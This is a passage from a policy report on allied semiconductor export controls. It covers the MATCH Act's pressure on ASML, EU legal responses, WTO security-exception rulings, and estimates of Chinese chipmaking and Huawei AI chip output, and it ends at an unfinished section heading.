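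Sjoerdsma also said that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. This goes further than the House substitute, which would not automatically bar ASML's less advanced "dry" lithography machines from ordinary Chinese factories and would exempt existing foreign-owned plants from the countrywide ban. Still, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%, according to IO+.

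Dassen's figure comes to more than €4.5 billion a year, based on 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. That is several times the usual estimates of ASML's service revenue from China, so he was probably counting lost machine sales as well. The company now expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, down from 33% in 2025, and its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. ASML can therefore afford the loss more easily than it could have a few years ago, though the Dutch government has a strong incentive to stress how bad it would be.

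Five EU governments backed the Netherlands in November, and IO+ reports that two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, have criticised the bill. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill affects the whole EU. The EU could use two instruments.

### What the EU could do

The EU adopted the first, the Blocking Statute, in 1996, after Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for some kinds of business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex without permission from the European Commission, which can grant it if disobeying would seriously harm the company or the EU. European courts won't enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company harmed by their application can sue for damages.

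The Commission can add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within two months. ASML would then break European law if it obeyed the act and American law if it did not. It would also risk the penalties that China threatens if it stopped work because Washington ordered it to.

Experience suggests that the Blocking Statute would not protect ASML much. In 2018 the Commission extended the statute to cover the sanctions that President Trump was restoring on Iran. Large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway, because the American market and banks mattered more to them than Iran did. ASML needs the United States even more than they did, since it has a major subsidiary there and sells machines to American chipmakers.

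The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments rather than companies. It defines coercion as using or threatening a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy, in a way that interferes with its sovereign choices. The MATCH Act very nearly fits that definition, since it sets a deadline for allied governments to change their export rules and threatens their firms if they don't.

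The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. A qualified majority of governments must then agree that coercion exists, normally within eight to ten weeks. After that, the EU tries to negotiate before it retaliates. The first two steps alone could take longer than the 150 days, but the Commission can act on a threat, so it could start early.

The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services or investment, or exclusion from public contracts. It could also restrict exports, including those of ASML's machines to American factories. Washington would take that seriously, because Intel and Micron can't make their most advanced chips without those machines. But the restrictions would also hurt ASML, and European governments that depend on American military protection would hesitate to approve them. A credible threat to use the instrument might still win the Dutch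 a longer deadline or more generous servicing licences.

It would be simplest for ASML if the Dutch government refused the licences itself. ASML would then be following Dutch law, the Blocking Statute would not apply, and Washington would get the restrictions it wanted.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Washington last tried something similar over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and barred American companies from supplying equipment for Soviet oil and gas transport. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that used American designs under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

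Several of those European firms, including John Brown in Scotland and AEG-Kanis in West Germany, were building turbines to a General Electric design. The British government used a law against foreign interference in trade to forbid John Brown and other British companies to comply with the American order. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The West German and Italian governments also wanted the contracts honoured.

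A court in The Hague ruled on the same question in September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The judge ordered it to deliver, finding no basis in international law for applying the American ban to a Dutch company.

Washington cut several of the companies off from American goods and technology, but the deliveries went ahead. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced that the allies had agreed to strengthen controls on strategic goods, study their dependence on Soviet energy and coordinate export credits. France denied being a party to any such agreement.

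The sanctions had divided NATO and hurt American exporters without stopping the pipeline. They were also hard to defend while American farmers were selling grain to the Soviet Union. European critics now see a similar inconsistency in Nvidia's sales to China.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might fare better than Reagan's 1982 pipeline sanctions. Reagan acted with little consultation, whereas talks over chipmaking machines have gone on for years. The Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted some American authority over foreign-made machines, for example to stop smuggling through other countries. European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while a ban on sales to China would threaten particular companies. The last reason is weaker for the Netherlands, where Sjoerdsma calls the matter part of the core of the economy.

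A more important difference is how much the firms still need from the United States. In 1982 General Electric had already shipped some of the turbine rotors, and a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make more, so European firms could finish much of the work without further American help. ASML needs American parts and technology year after year, so a denial order would hurt it much more than it hurt John Brown. Washington therefore has a good chance of stopping new sales even if the Dutch government never agrees.

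Reagan could also end his sanctions whenever he chose, whereas a president could not repeal the MATCH Act. But officials could back down without saying so, by accepting a modest Dutch rule as having "the same practical effect" or by granting most servicing licences. Allied governments know this, so even a statute doesn't make the threat certain.

American law also cannot make Dutch inspectors look hard for violations or make Dutch officials share what they know. In 1982, Reagan announced that the allies had promised to tighten their own controls only when he gave up trying to impose American controls on them.

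## What do trade-law cases allow?

A government that objects to a chip control can challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most export restrictions under Article XI. Article XXI lets a state break that rule, or any other in the treaty, to protect its essential security.

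### The rule and the exception

Under Article XI, a government may tax exports but may not ban or limit them, whether by quota, licence or other means. In 2022, a panel ruled that Indonesia's restriction on nickel exports was illegal (JETRO, 2022). Under the "most favoured nation" rule in Article I, a government that gives an advantage to goods bound for one member must give it to like goods bound for every other member. Requiring a licence to send a chip to China but not to Germany appears to break both articles.

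Restrictions on servicing are harder to challenge. The GATT covers spare parts, because they are goods, but not an engineer's visit. The WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign firms that want to enter a market, so it gives China little help against a government that stops its own engineers from going there.

Article XXI(b) allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three heads:

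- it relates to nuclear materials
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military
- the state takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations"

Governments disagree about whether the words "which it considers" let a state decide only whether its action is necessary, or also whether there is an emergency.

### The Transit test

The WTO first ruled on the security exception in 2019, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. The case concerned bans and detours that Russia imposed between 2014 and 2016 on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that a WTO panel had no power to review its security decisions, and the United States, a third party in the case, also said the question was not one for judges. The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*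 (2019) rejected both arguments but still ruled for Russia.

The panel reasoned that the three heads would be pointless if each state could decide for itself whether it met them. When a state claims an emergency, a panel must therefore check four things:

1. There is a war or other emergency. The panel described this as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough on their own.
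2. The state acted during that emergency.
3. The state has identified its essential security interests in good faith. It must give more detail the further the situation is from war.
4. It is at least plausible that the measure protects those interests.

If the measure passes, the state alone decides whether it was necessary, so the panel can't ask whether a milder one would have worked. Russia's measures passed easily because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict in Ukraine. The panel called Russia's thin explanation of its interests "minimally satisfactory". Its example of bad faith was a state relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests.

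One state, Saudi Arabia, has failed the fourth step. In 2020 a panel accepted that the country's break with Qatar was an emergency but found no connection between that emergency and the Saudi refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

### Steel and Hong Kong

The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. The first concerned its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which it said protected industries that its armed forces need. It cited worldwide overcapacity in steelmaking as the emergency, but WTO (2022), the panel report on China's complaint, found that this did not qualify as one.

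*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022), a trade-law blog post, expresses doubt that the result would have changed if Washington had pointed to China or the war in Ukraine instead to justify the tariffs. Washington could make a much better case of this kind for chip controls, because chips matter directly to Chinese weapons.

In the steel rulings, the panel on China's complaint also found that exempting Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea from the tariffs broke the most-favoured-nation rule. Raja (2022), in *Trade: US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*, reports that the import quotas for Argentina, Brazil and South Korea also broke Article XI. South Korea had accepted its quota in exchange for an exemption from the steel tariff, so a deal negotiated with an ally led to further violations.

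The second set of rulings concerned labels. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Washington required goods made there to be marked "China". Hong Kong, which is a separate WTO member, filed a complaint. The WTO panel applied a stricter test than the Transit panel had. It said that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity" and amount to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States and Hong Kong were still trading much as before and still had agreements on tax, parcels and air services, so the panel found no emergency.

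Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, think that the United States would probably have lost even with stronger evidence. But the Hong Kong panel also said that the security exceptions for nuclear materials and military supply do not depend on how grave the situation is. That could help to defend chip controls, since a state that restricts chips because they supply a foreign military may not have to prove an emergency.

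### Washington's veto

The United States maintains that each state alone can judge its own security. In the *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that handles American trade disputes, argues on grammatical grounds that the phrase about an emergency limits when a state may act, not which interests it may protect. Late in the steel case, the United States also argued as a fallback that it had acted in an emergency, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023).

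The United States holds that a country hurt by a security measure can bring only a "non-violation" claim. In such a claim, the country argues that it lost a benefit it could reasonably have expected, even though nobody broke a rule. These claims are hard to win. A successful one might bring compensation, but the other country could keep the measure.

Washington can also keep a measure after losing. A panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. It has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because Washington has blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling in January 2023. It had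 already said it would keep the labels and would not "cede our judgment" on security to the WTO, according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*.

The Netherlands and Japan are more exposed to legal challenge than the United States. The EU, Japan and China have all joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators, but the United States has not. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against Dutch or Japanese controls but not against American ones. An ally that copies an American rule takes on a legal risk that the United States does not face, and it can reasonably ask for something in return.

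### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

The first WTO dispute over chip materials was between two American allies. In July 2019 Japan tightened its rules on exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, an etching gas. Korean factories had relied on bulk licences that lasted up to three years, but under the new rules their Japanese suppliers needed a licence for each contract, and a decision could take 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of most trusted destinations.

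South Korean officials complained in Geneva that Japan had given no reason for its export controls beyond "damage of trust", according to BSS's *S. Korea airs concern over Japan's curbs on exports of tech-related material* (2019). Eight months earlier, South Korea's supreme court had ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the Second World War. South Korea saw the controls as retaliation. Japan denied this and said that South Korea's own controls on sensitive goods were inadequate.

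South Korea began WTO case DS590 on 11 September 2019 by requesting consultations, the first formal stage (WTO's *Japan* (2019)). It argued that the licences restricted exports, that Japan had singled it out, and that Japan was administering its rules unreasonably. Japan replied that the measures followed international guidelines on export control (Shiojiri, *Japan's Measures on Export Control to the Republic of Korea*).

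Japan could hardly have claimed an emergency under the Hong Kong test, since Japan and South Korea were still trading and sharing military intelligence. The exception for military supplies would have suited its case better, because hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons. But Japan would have had to explain why its concern became urgent so soon after the court ruling.

No panel heard these arguments. South Korea suspended the case in November 2019, on the day it also put off ending an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. It revived the complaint in June 2020, and WTO members agreed to set up a panel the next month. On 6 March 2023 South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the labourers. On 23 March Japan lifted the restrictions on the three materials and South Korea withdrew its complaint. The complaint gave Seoul something to offer in return, but the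 settlement over forced labour explains the end of the controls much better.

By then South Korea depended less on Japan for hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials. In August 2019 its government had announced a plan to secure supplies of 100 key materials, parts and machines, with public money for research. The Korean firms Soulbrain and SK Materials began making very pure hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2022. Japanese producers lost sales because of a dispute unrelated to their product. The American company DuPont agreed to make photoresist for EUV in South Korea, but Japan remained the main foreign source of photoresist, which is harder to copy.

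### China's complaint against the United States

On 12 December 2022, China challenged the American controls of October 2022 at the WTO in case DS615. It filed its request, WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), under the agreements on goods, services, intellectual property and investment. Its main claims under the goods agreement are that the controls restrict exports, contrary to Article XI, and discriminate against China, contrary to Article I. *China's chip suit at WTO aims to safeguard supply chains* (Ma and Li, 2022) reports that Chinese officials presented the case as a defence of multilateralism and of stable chip supply chains.

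The US replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national security, PC Gamer reported in *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. The American ambassador, Pagán (2023), agreed to the request but repeated that WTO judges could not review security matters.

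If the case reached a panel, the panel could rule either way. Tension over Taiwan might well count as an emergency under the Transit test, but under the Hong Kong test, the large trade between the United States and China would weigh against finding an emergency. Washington could cite the drafting history. In 1947 an American delegate told negotiators that the emergency clause was meant for situations like the one before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had put exports under rigid control. But war was already under way in Europe when the United States imposed those controls.

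The exception for military supplies would avoid this problem, but Washington would have to explain how banning chip sales to ordinary Chinese cloud companies relates to supplying the military.

The case was still in consultations at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's annual report. China could have requested a panel after 60 days but is not known to have done so in almost four years. One reason is probably that Washington would appeal any defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling would be left unadopted. Another may be that China now has extensive export controls, including on minerals, and would want to defend them under Article XXI, the security exception. A ruling that narrowed the exception would make those controls easier for other countries to challenge.

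In April 2023 China also asked at a WTO meeting whether the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had made a deal on chip exports. It is not known to have filed a formal case against Japan or the Netherlands since then. It has relied more on measures it can impose without a WTO ruling, such as the deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane.

### Has a ruling ever changed a chip control?

No ruling is known to have changed a chip control that a government defended on security grounds. The nearest example is a commercial dispute. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost. The Japanese trade ministry monitored export prices, pressured firms that sold too cheaply, and sometimes took up to three months to issue export licences. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that both the pressure and the delays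 broke Article XI, although no Japanese law set a minimum price. Japan then loosened the monitoring.

The 1988 ruling suggests that an export control can be challenged even if it isn't written into law. For example, China could have argued that telling ASML's Chinese customers not to expect licences from January 2024 was itself an export restriction. The ruling also shows that a third party can successfully challenge a deal between the United States and an ally. However, Japan had not claimed a security reason, and the losing side could not then leave a dispute unresolved, as it can now, by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges.

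### Which terms weaken a security defence?

A narrow security reason is easier to defend than an economic one. The Japanese trade ministry's stated aim of preventing military use fits the second head of Article XXI closely, as do the "surgical" measures that the Dutch trade minister prefers. It would be much harder to defend before a panel the Dutch cabinet's 2020 goal of preserving "Dutch technological leadership" or the MATCH Act's promise of a level playing field for American toolmakers. A control can serve both purposes, and a panel might accept it if the security purpose is real, but the complaining country could cite every official statement about market share as evidence that an economic aim had been relabelled as security.

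Side payments and exemptions could also provide such evidence. No panel has yet decided how much they matter to the security defence, because the steel panels rejected the defence before reaching that question. The steel exemptions broke Article I, but the defence failed for other reasons. Under the Transit test, side payments and exemptions would matter at the third and fourth steps, which assess good faith and plausibility.

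| Term of the bargain | Likely effect on the security defence |
|---|---|
| Exemption for a country that applies the same control itself | Small, since a government still checks each sale |
| Supervised exemption for an ally's factories in China | Moderate, and greater if the factory makes the very product at issue |
| Tariff relief for the ally | Little, though the lower tariff may itself break Article I |
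| Licence in return for investment or a share of revenue | Serious, since the state has put a price on the danger |

The clearest example of the last kind is the American decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. A Chinese lawyer would object that giving the Treasury a share does not make a dangerous chip safe to sell. American policy looks more principled in the case of SK Hynix's Dalian factory, where Washington did not approve more machines despite the offer of a $45 billion investment. But the fourth step requires only that the measure not be implausible, so a control with a strong military purpose would probably pass despite a few bad bargains.

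### Would an AI safety reason do better?

None of these cases involved a danger from the technology itself. A government might restrict chips because it fears that a developer could lose control of a powerful model, or that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Those fears fit "essential security interests" well, since the WTO's Transit panel interpreted the phrase to include protecting the population from external threats.

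AI chip controls are hard to fit under any of the grounds in the GATT security exception. Nuclear materials have their own ground, so a state can restrict uranium in peacetime without proving an emergency, but the drafters of 1947 could not have made similar provision for AI chips. The ground for military supplies is hard to apply to chips for a civilian data centre, which doesn't normally supply an army. The emergency ground concerns relations between states, so a dangerous technology would not qualify unless it had badly damaged those relations. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues depends on cooperation between China and the United States, and that cooperation would itself be evidence that there was no emergency.

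A government could also rely on Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health and requires no emergency. But here the panel judges necessity, and it can ask whether a less restrictive measure would do. If exporters could fit chips with location verification, a challenger might argue that a ban was unnecessary. Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, so an exemption for an ally would need a safety reason, such as inspections that the ally accepts and others refuse. A government would struggle to explain why chips are too dangerous to export if it let its own companies use the same chips to train models of any size.

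WTO members could also agree to waive the rules. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel armies from funding themselves with diamonds. Its members refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Members of an AI treaty that withheld chips from outsiders could ask for a similar waiver, but WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so any outsider that belonged to the WTO could try to block it.

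## How much chipmaking capacity did delays and exemptions let through?

The allies' delays and exemptions let China keep buying a great deal of chipmaking equipment. It imported $47.1 billion worth in 2024, the first full year of the Dutch and Japanese controls, according to the customs data in TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Much of it went to factories that make ordinary chips. How much the concessions helped Chinese AI depends on how many machines reached advanced production lines, and on whether China had enough memory to turn those lines' output into AI chips.

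### What China bought, and from whom

Japan was the largest source in 2024, with 30% of the total. Customs data show where a shipment started, which is often not the home country of the company that sold it.

| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $14.3 billion | $6.4 billion in the first half |
| Singapore | about $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Malaysia | under $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
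| United States | about $3 billion | about $2 billion |

The 2025 figures for Singapore, Malaysia and the United States come from Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, and the 2024 figures are calculated from its growth rates. Direct American shipments fell to their lowest level since 2017, but American toolmakers now build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia.

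Nikkei Asia counts more than $42 billion of equipment imports from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands for 2020 to 2025. Its six-year total for Japan is only three times TrendForce's figure for 2024, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of equipment.

For its investigation *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data over 11 months from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, covering their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It took the companies' figures as accurate and did not look for illegal sales. The five companies' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of their total revenue, and 66% more than in 2022. The committee estimates that they have 80% to 85% of the world market, so $38 billion is consistent with the customs total.

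The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, which is the best direct measure of what the allies' looser rules let through. A company counted as restricted if it was on the Entity List, on a list of firms Americans may not invest in, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion to companies that were already restricted, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American firms together sold $786 million, 56% less than in 2022, while the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled over the same period.

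China got equipment from American toolmakers as well as allied ones. Two of the American companies got 20% of their 2024 revenue from Chinese companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, but only 2% from companies already restricted when they bought. Lam's sales to companies already restricted at the time of sale fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to those restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. BIS also approved 149 of the 262 license applications that two toolmakers made to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, though the approvals were very unlikely to cover the most advanced machines.

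### The rush of 2023 and what followed it

The committee's figures for ASML show how quickly its machines began going to China. They give China's share of the machines ASML sold each year, by number:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese buyers had good reason to hurry in 2023, because the Netherlands announced its controls in March but allowed deliveries until the end of the year. ASML instead attributes its sales to China to a backlog of orders, saying it had "underserved" the country before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

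The figures for dry machines partly support ASML. Their share also nearly doubled, although no Dutch deadline applied to them, so a general expansion of Chinese factories must explain part of the rise. Stockpiling probably explains why the immersion share grew faster.

The exemption for older models then let through more machines than the delay had. Chinese orders for the newly barred NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, but orders for the NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could still buy, nearly tripled. China's share of ASML's immersion machines therefore rose more in the year after the deadline than in the year before it. The NXT:1980i is less precise than the barred models but can also make 7-nanometre chips.

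China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. The 33% figure sometimes given for 2025 probably excludes servicing. ASML (2025) forecast that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, and it now expects China's share to be about 20%.

China's share of ASML's sales has almost halved in two years, mostly because sales elsewhere have grown. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion this year, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). China's share, a fifth of that, would be about €8.9 billion, compared with roughly €9.5 billion in 2025 and €10.2 billion in 2024, a fall of about an eighth over the two years.

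### Memory bought in the last month

The delay that most weakened AI controls was Washington's own. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month. It puts China's total purchases of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung.

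The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks. That one month's purchases were therefore enough for 875,000 chips, or about 700,000 if a fifth fail in packaging. Huawei produced about 800,000 AI chips of all kinds in all of 2025.

No government has published a count of these stacks, and Epoch AI uses the same 13 million figure, so it does not provide an independent check. Seoul did not have to bargain for the month's notice, and Samsung only had to ship quickly to take advantage of it. If the estimate is even half right, that notice did more for Chinese AI chip production than any documented concession to an ally.

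### How many AI chips came out

SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They add that its yields are poor, so many of the chips on each wafer don't work. The problem is worst for large AI chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

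Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for the same year.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Chips made in China |
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | All chips, including those with foreign parts |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | The same |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 (forecast) | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chips using CXMT's HBM |
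| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | All chips, including those with foreign parts |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | The same, plus chips with slower memory |

Foreign parts are the main reason for the gap in 2025. An AI processor contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and it combined many of them with Samsung's memory. An estimate limited to chips made in China may leave out these dies.

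Huawei's revenue suggests that the higher total is closer to the truth. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If it had sold only 200,000 chips in 2025, the average price would have been $37,500, close to the roughly $40,000 price of Nvidia's much faster B300. At 800,000 chips, the average would have been about $9,400, which is more plausible.

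Analysts differ on whether China's supply of foreign HBM lasted into 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out around the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks that stockpiled and smuggled stacks still supported 430,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI also counts 750,000 units of a new chip for that year, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory of a kind that CXMT already makes in quantity. This chip works well when an AI model is reading a user's request, but it is worse at generating the answer, which depends more on fast memory.

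Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on Chinese-made HBM, and that number may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

CXMT is improving quickly in ordinary memory. In September it announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

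### How China's output compares

A count of chips makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because its chips are slower. Epoch AI therefore divides each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's estimated 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s on that measure, and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% if we take the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia. Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's domestic AI computing power, so China's whole output might equal 1.1 million H100s. But the allied side also includes Google, AMD and others, so comparing China with Nvidia alone probably still overstates China's relative capacity.

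The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a lower estimate for Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia, which would put its present output below 0.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI gets a similar figure for 2026 when it assumes Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM. The two estimates may therefore differ more because of how much foreign and slower memory they include than because of their assumptions about China's factories.

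Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case, it would produce 12 million to 18 million in 2030, still well short of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. These comparisons leave out software, where Nvidia's lead widens the practical gap.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's existing supply of computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The CFR paper estimates that if Washington let Nvidia sell China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

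### What ten extra machines could make

Suppose an ally adopts a control six months late, and in that time a Chinese foundry receives ten immersion machines it otherwise could not have bought. The estimate of how many AI chips those machines could support assumes a machine speed and a number of exposures, and otherwise relies on Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

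| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per machine per month | 126,000 | 250 wafers an hour, working 70% of the time |
| Immersion exposures per advanced wafer | 50 | Assumed |
| Finished wafers per machine per month | 2,520 | 126,000 ÷ 50 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 143 | 300-millimetre wafer, allowing for its round edge |
| Share of dies that work | 35% | Defect rate explained below |
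| AI chips per wafer | 20 | Two dies per chip, a fifth lost in packaging |
| AI chips per machine per year | about 600,000 | 2,520 × 20 × 12 |

The share of dies that work follows from a standard formula:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but fewer than a fifth of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the older 910C would. This is probably why Huawei made its new dies smaller.

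Ten machines could therefore support production of about 6 million AI chips a year, equivalent to 3 million H100s. A later ban would not remove machines already delivered, so they would keep supporting that production for as long as they ran.

This is four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026, so something other than lithography must be limiting Huawei's production. The HBM version of the Ascend 950 needs at least four stacks of memory, so 6 million chips would need at least 24 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that enough memory is available for the chips. If they must use Chinese HBM, the total for 2026 drops to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, and extra lithography machines would not raise it.

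Among the manufacturing assumptions, yield matters most. If only half of the phone chips worked, ten machines would support 2.3 million AI chips a year, and if 90% worked, they would support nearly 13 million. The number of exposures matters less, with the result ranging from 8.6 million chips at 35 exposures to 4.3 million at 70. The foundry would also need enough etching and deposition machines, and it would use much of its capacity for phone chips.

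The delay in controlling immersion machines has probably added few AI chips to China's output up to 2026. It could add many more once China has enough memory, because China will still have the machines.

### If the allies had matched the American rules at once

The American rules of October 2022 targeted advanced factories and left most factories for older chips free to buy equipment. If the Netherlands and Japan had copied the rules that month, most of China's purchases would still have gone ahead.

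According to the committee's figures, companies already restricted at the time of sale provided 1.5% of the American toolmakers' revenue in 2024, but 9% of the combined revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron. By a rough estimate, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have sold those companies $3.5 billion less if their share had also been 1.5%. That is 9% of what China spent with the five toolmakers that year. Some of those sales would then have shifted to related companies that Washington had not yet listed, as seems to have happened with Lam's.

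Losing the machines would have mattered more than their price suggests, because SMIC could not have replaced a banned ASML machine with a Chinese one. A 2015 government plan called for Chinese immersion machines by 2025, but when the committee reported, SMIC was testing a prototype and China still had no commercially viable machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers' progress was not significant, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest in reassuring investors, but the orders for the NXT:1980i support his claim. SMIC would therefore have had fewer advanced lines and would probably have relied longer on the older immersion machines it already owned.

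Huawei's AI chip output would have changed much less, at least until 2026, because it depended on dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung. An immediate stop to HBM sales would have reduced that output far more.

Better alignment among allies on memory equipment could also still make a large difference. CXMT expected to be put on the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of machines, but Washington never listed it. To make HBM, a factory etches deep vertical holes through each memory die and fills them with metal to connect the stacked dies. American rules restrict Lam's machines for etching those holes, but Tokyo Electron's are still available, according to Epoch AI. Japanese suppliers can therefore help CXMT with the step that limits Chinese AI chips.

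Current controls also do not cover the machines that Besi, another Dutch firm, makes to bond dies directly together. Huawei needs this kind of bonding for its plan to stack processors. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the final quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of that year. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal because Besi's machines have other uses too.

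### Did the controls speed up China's toolmakers?

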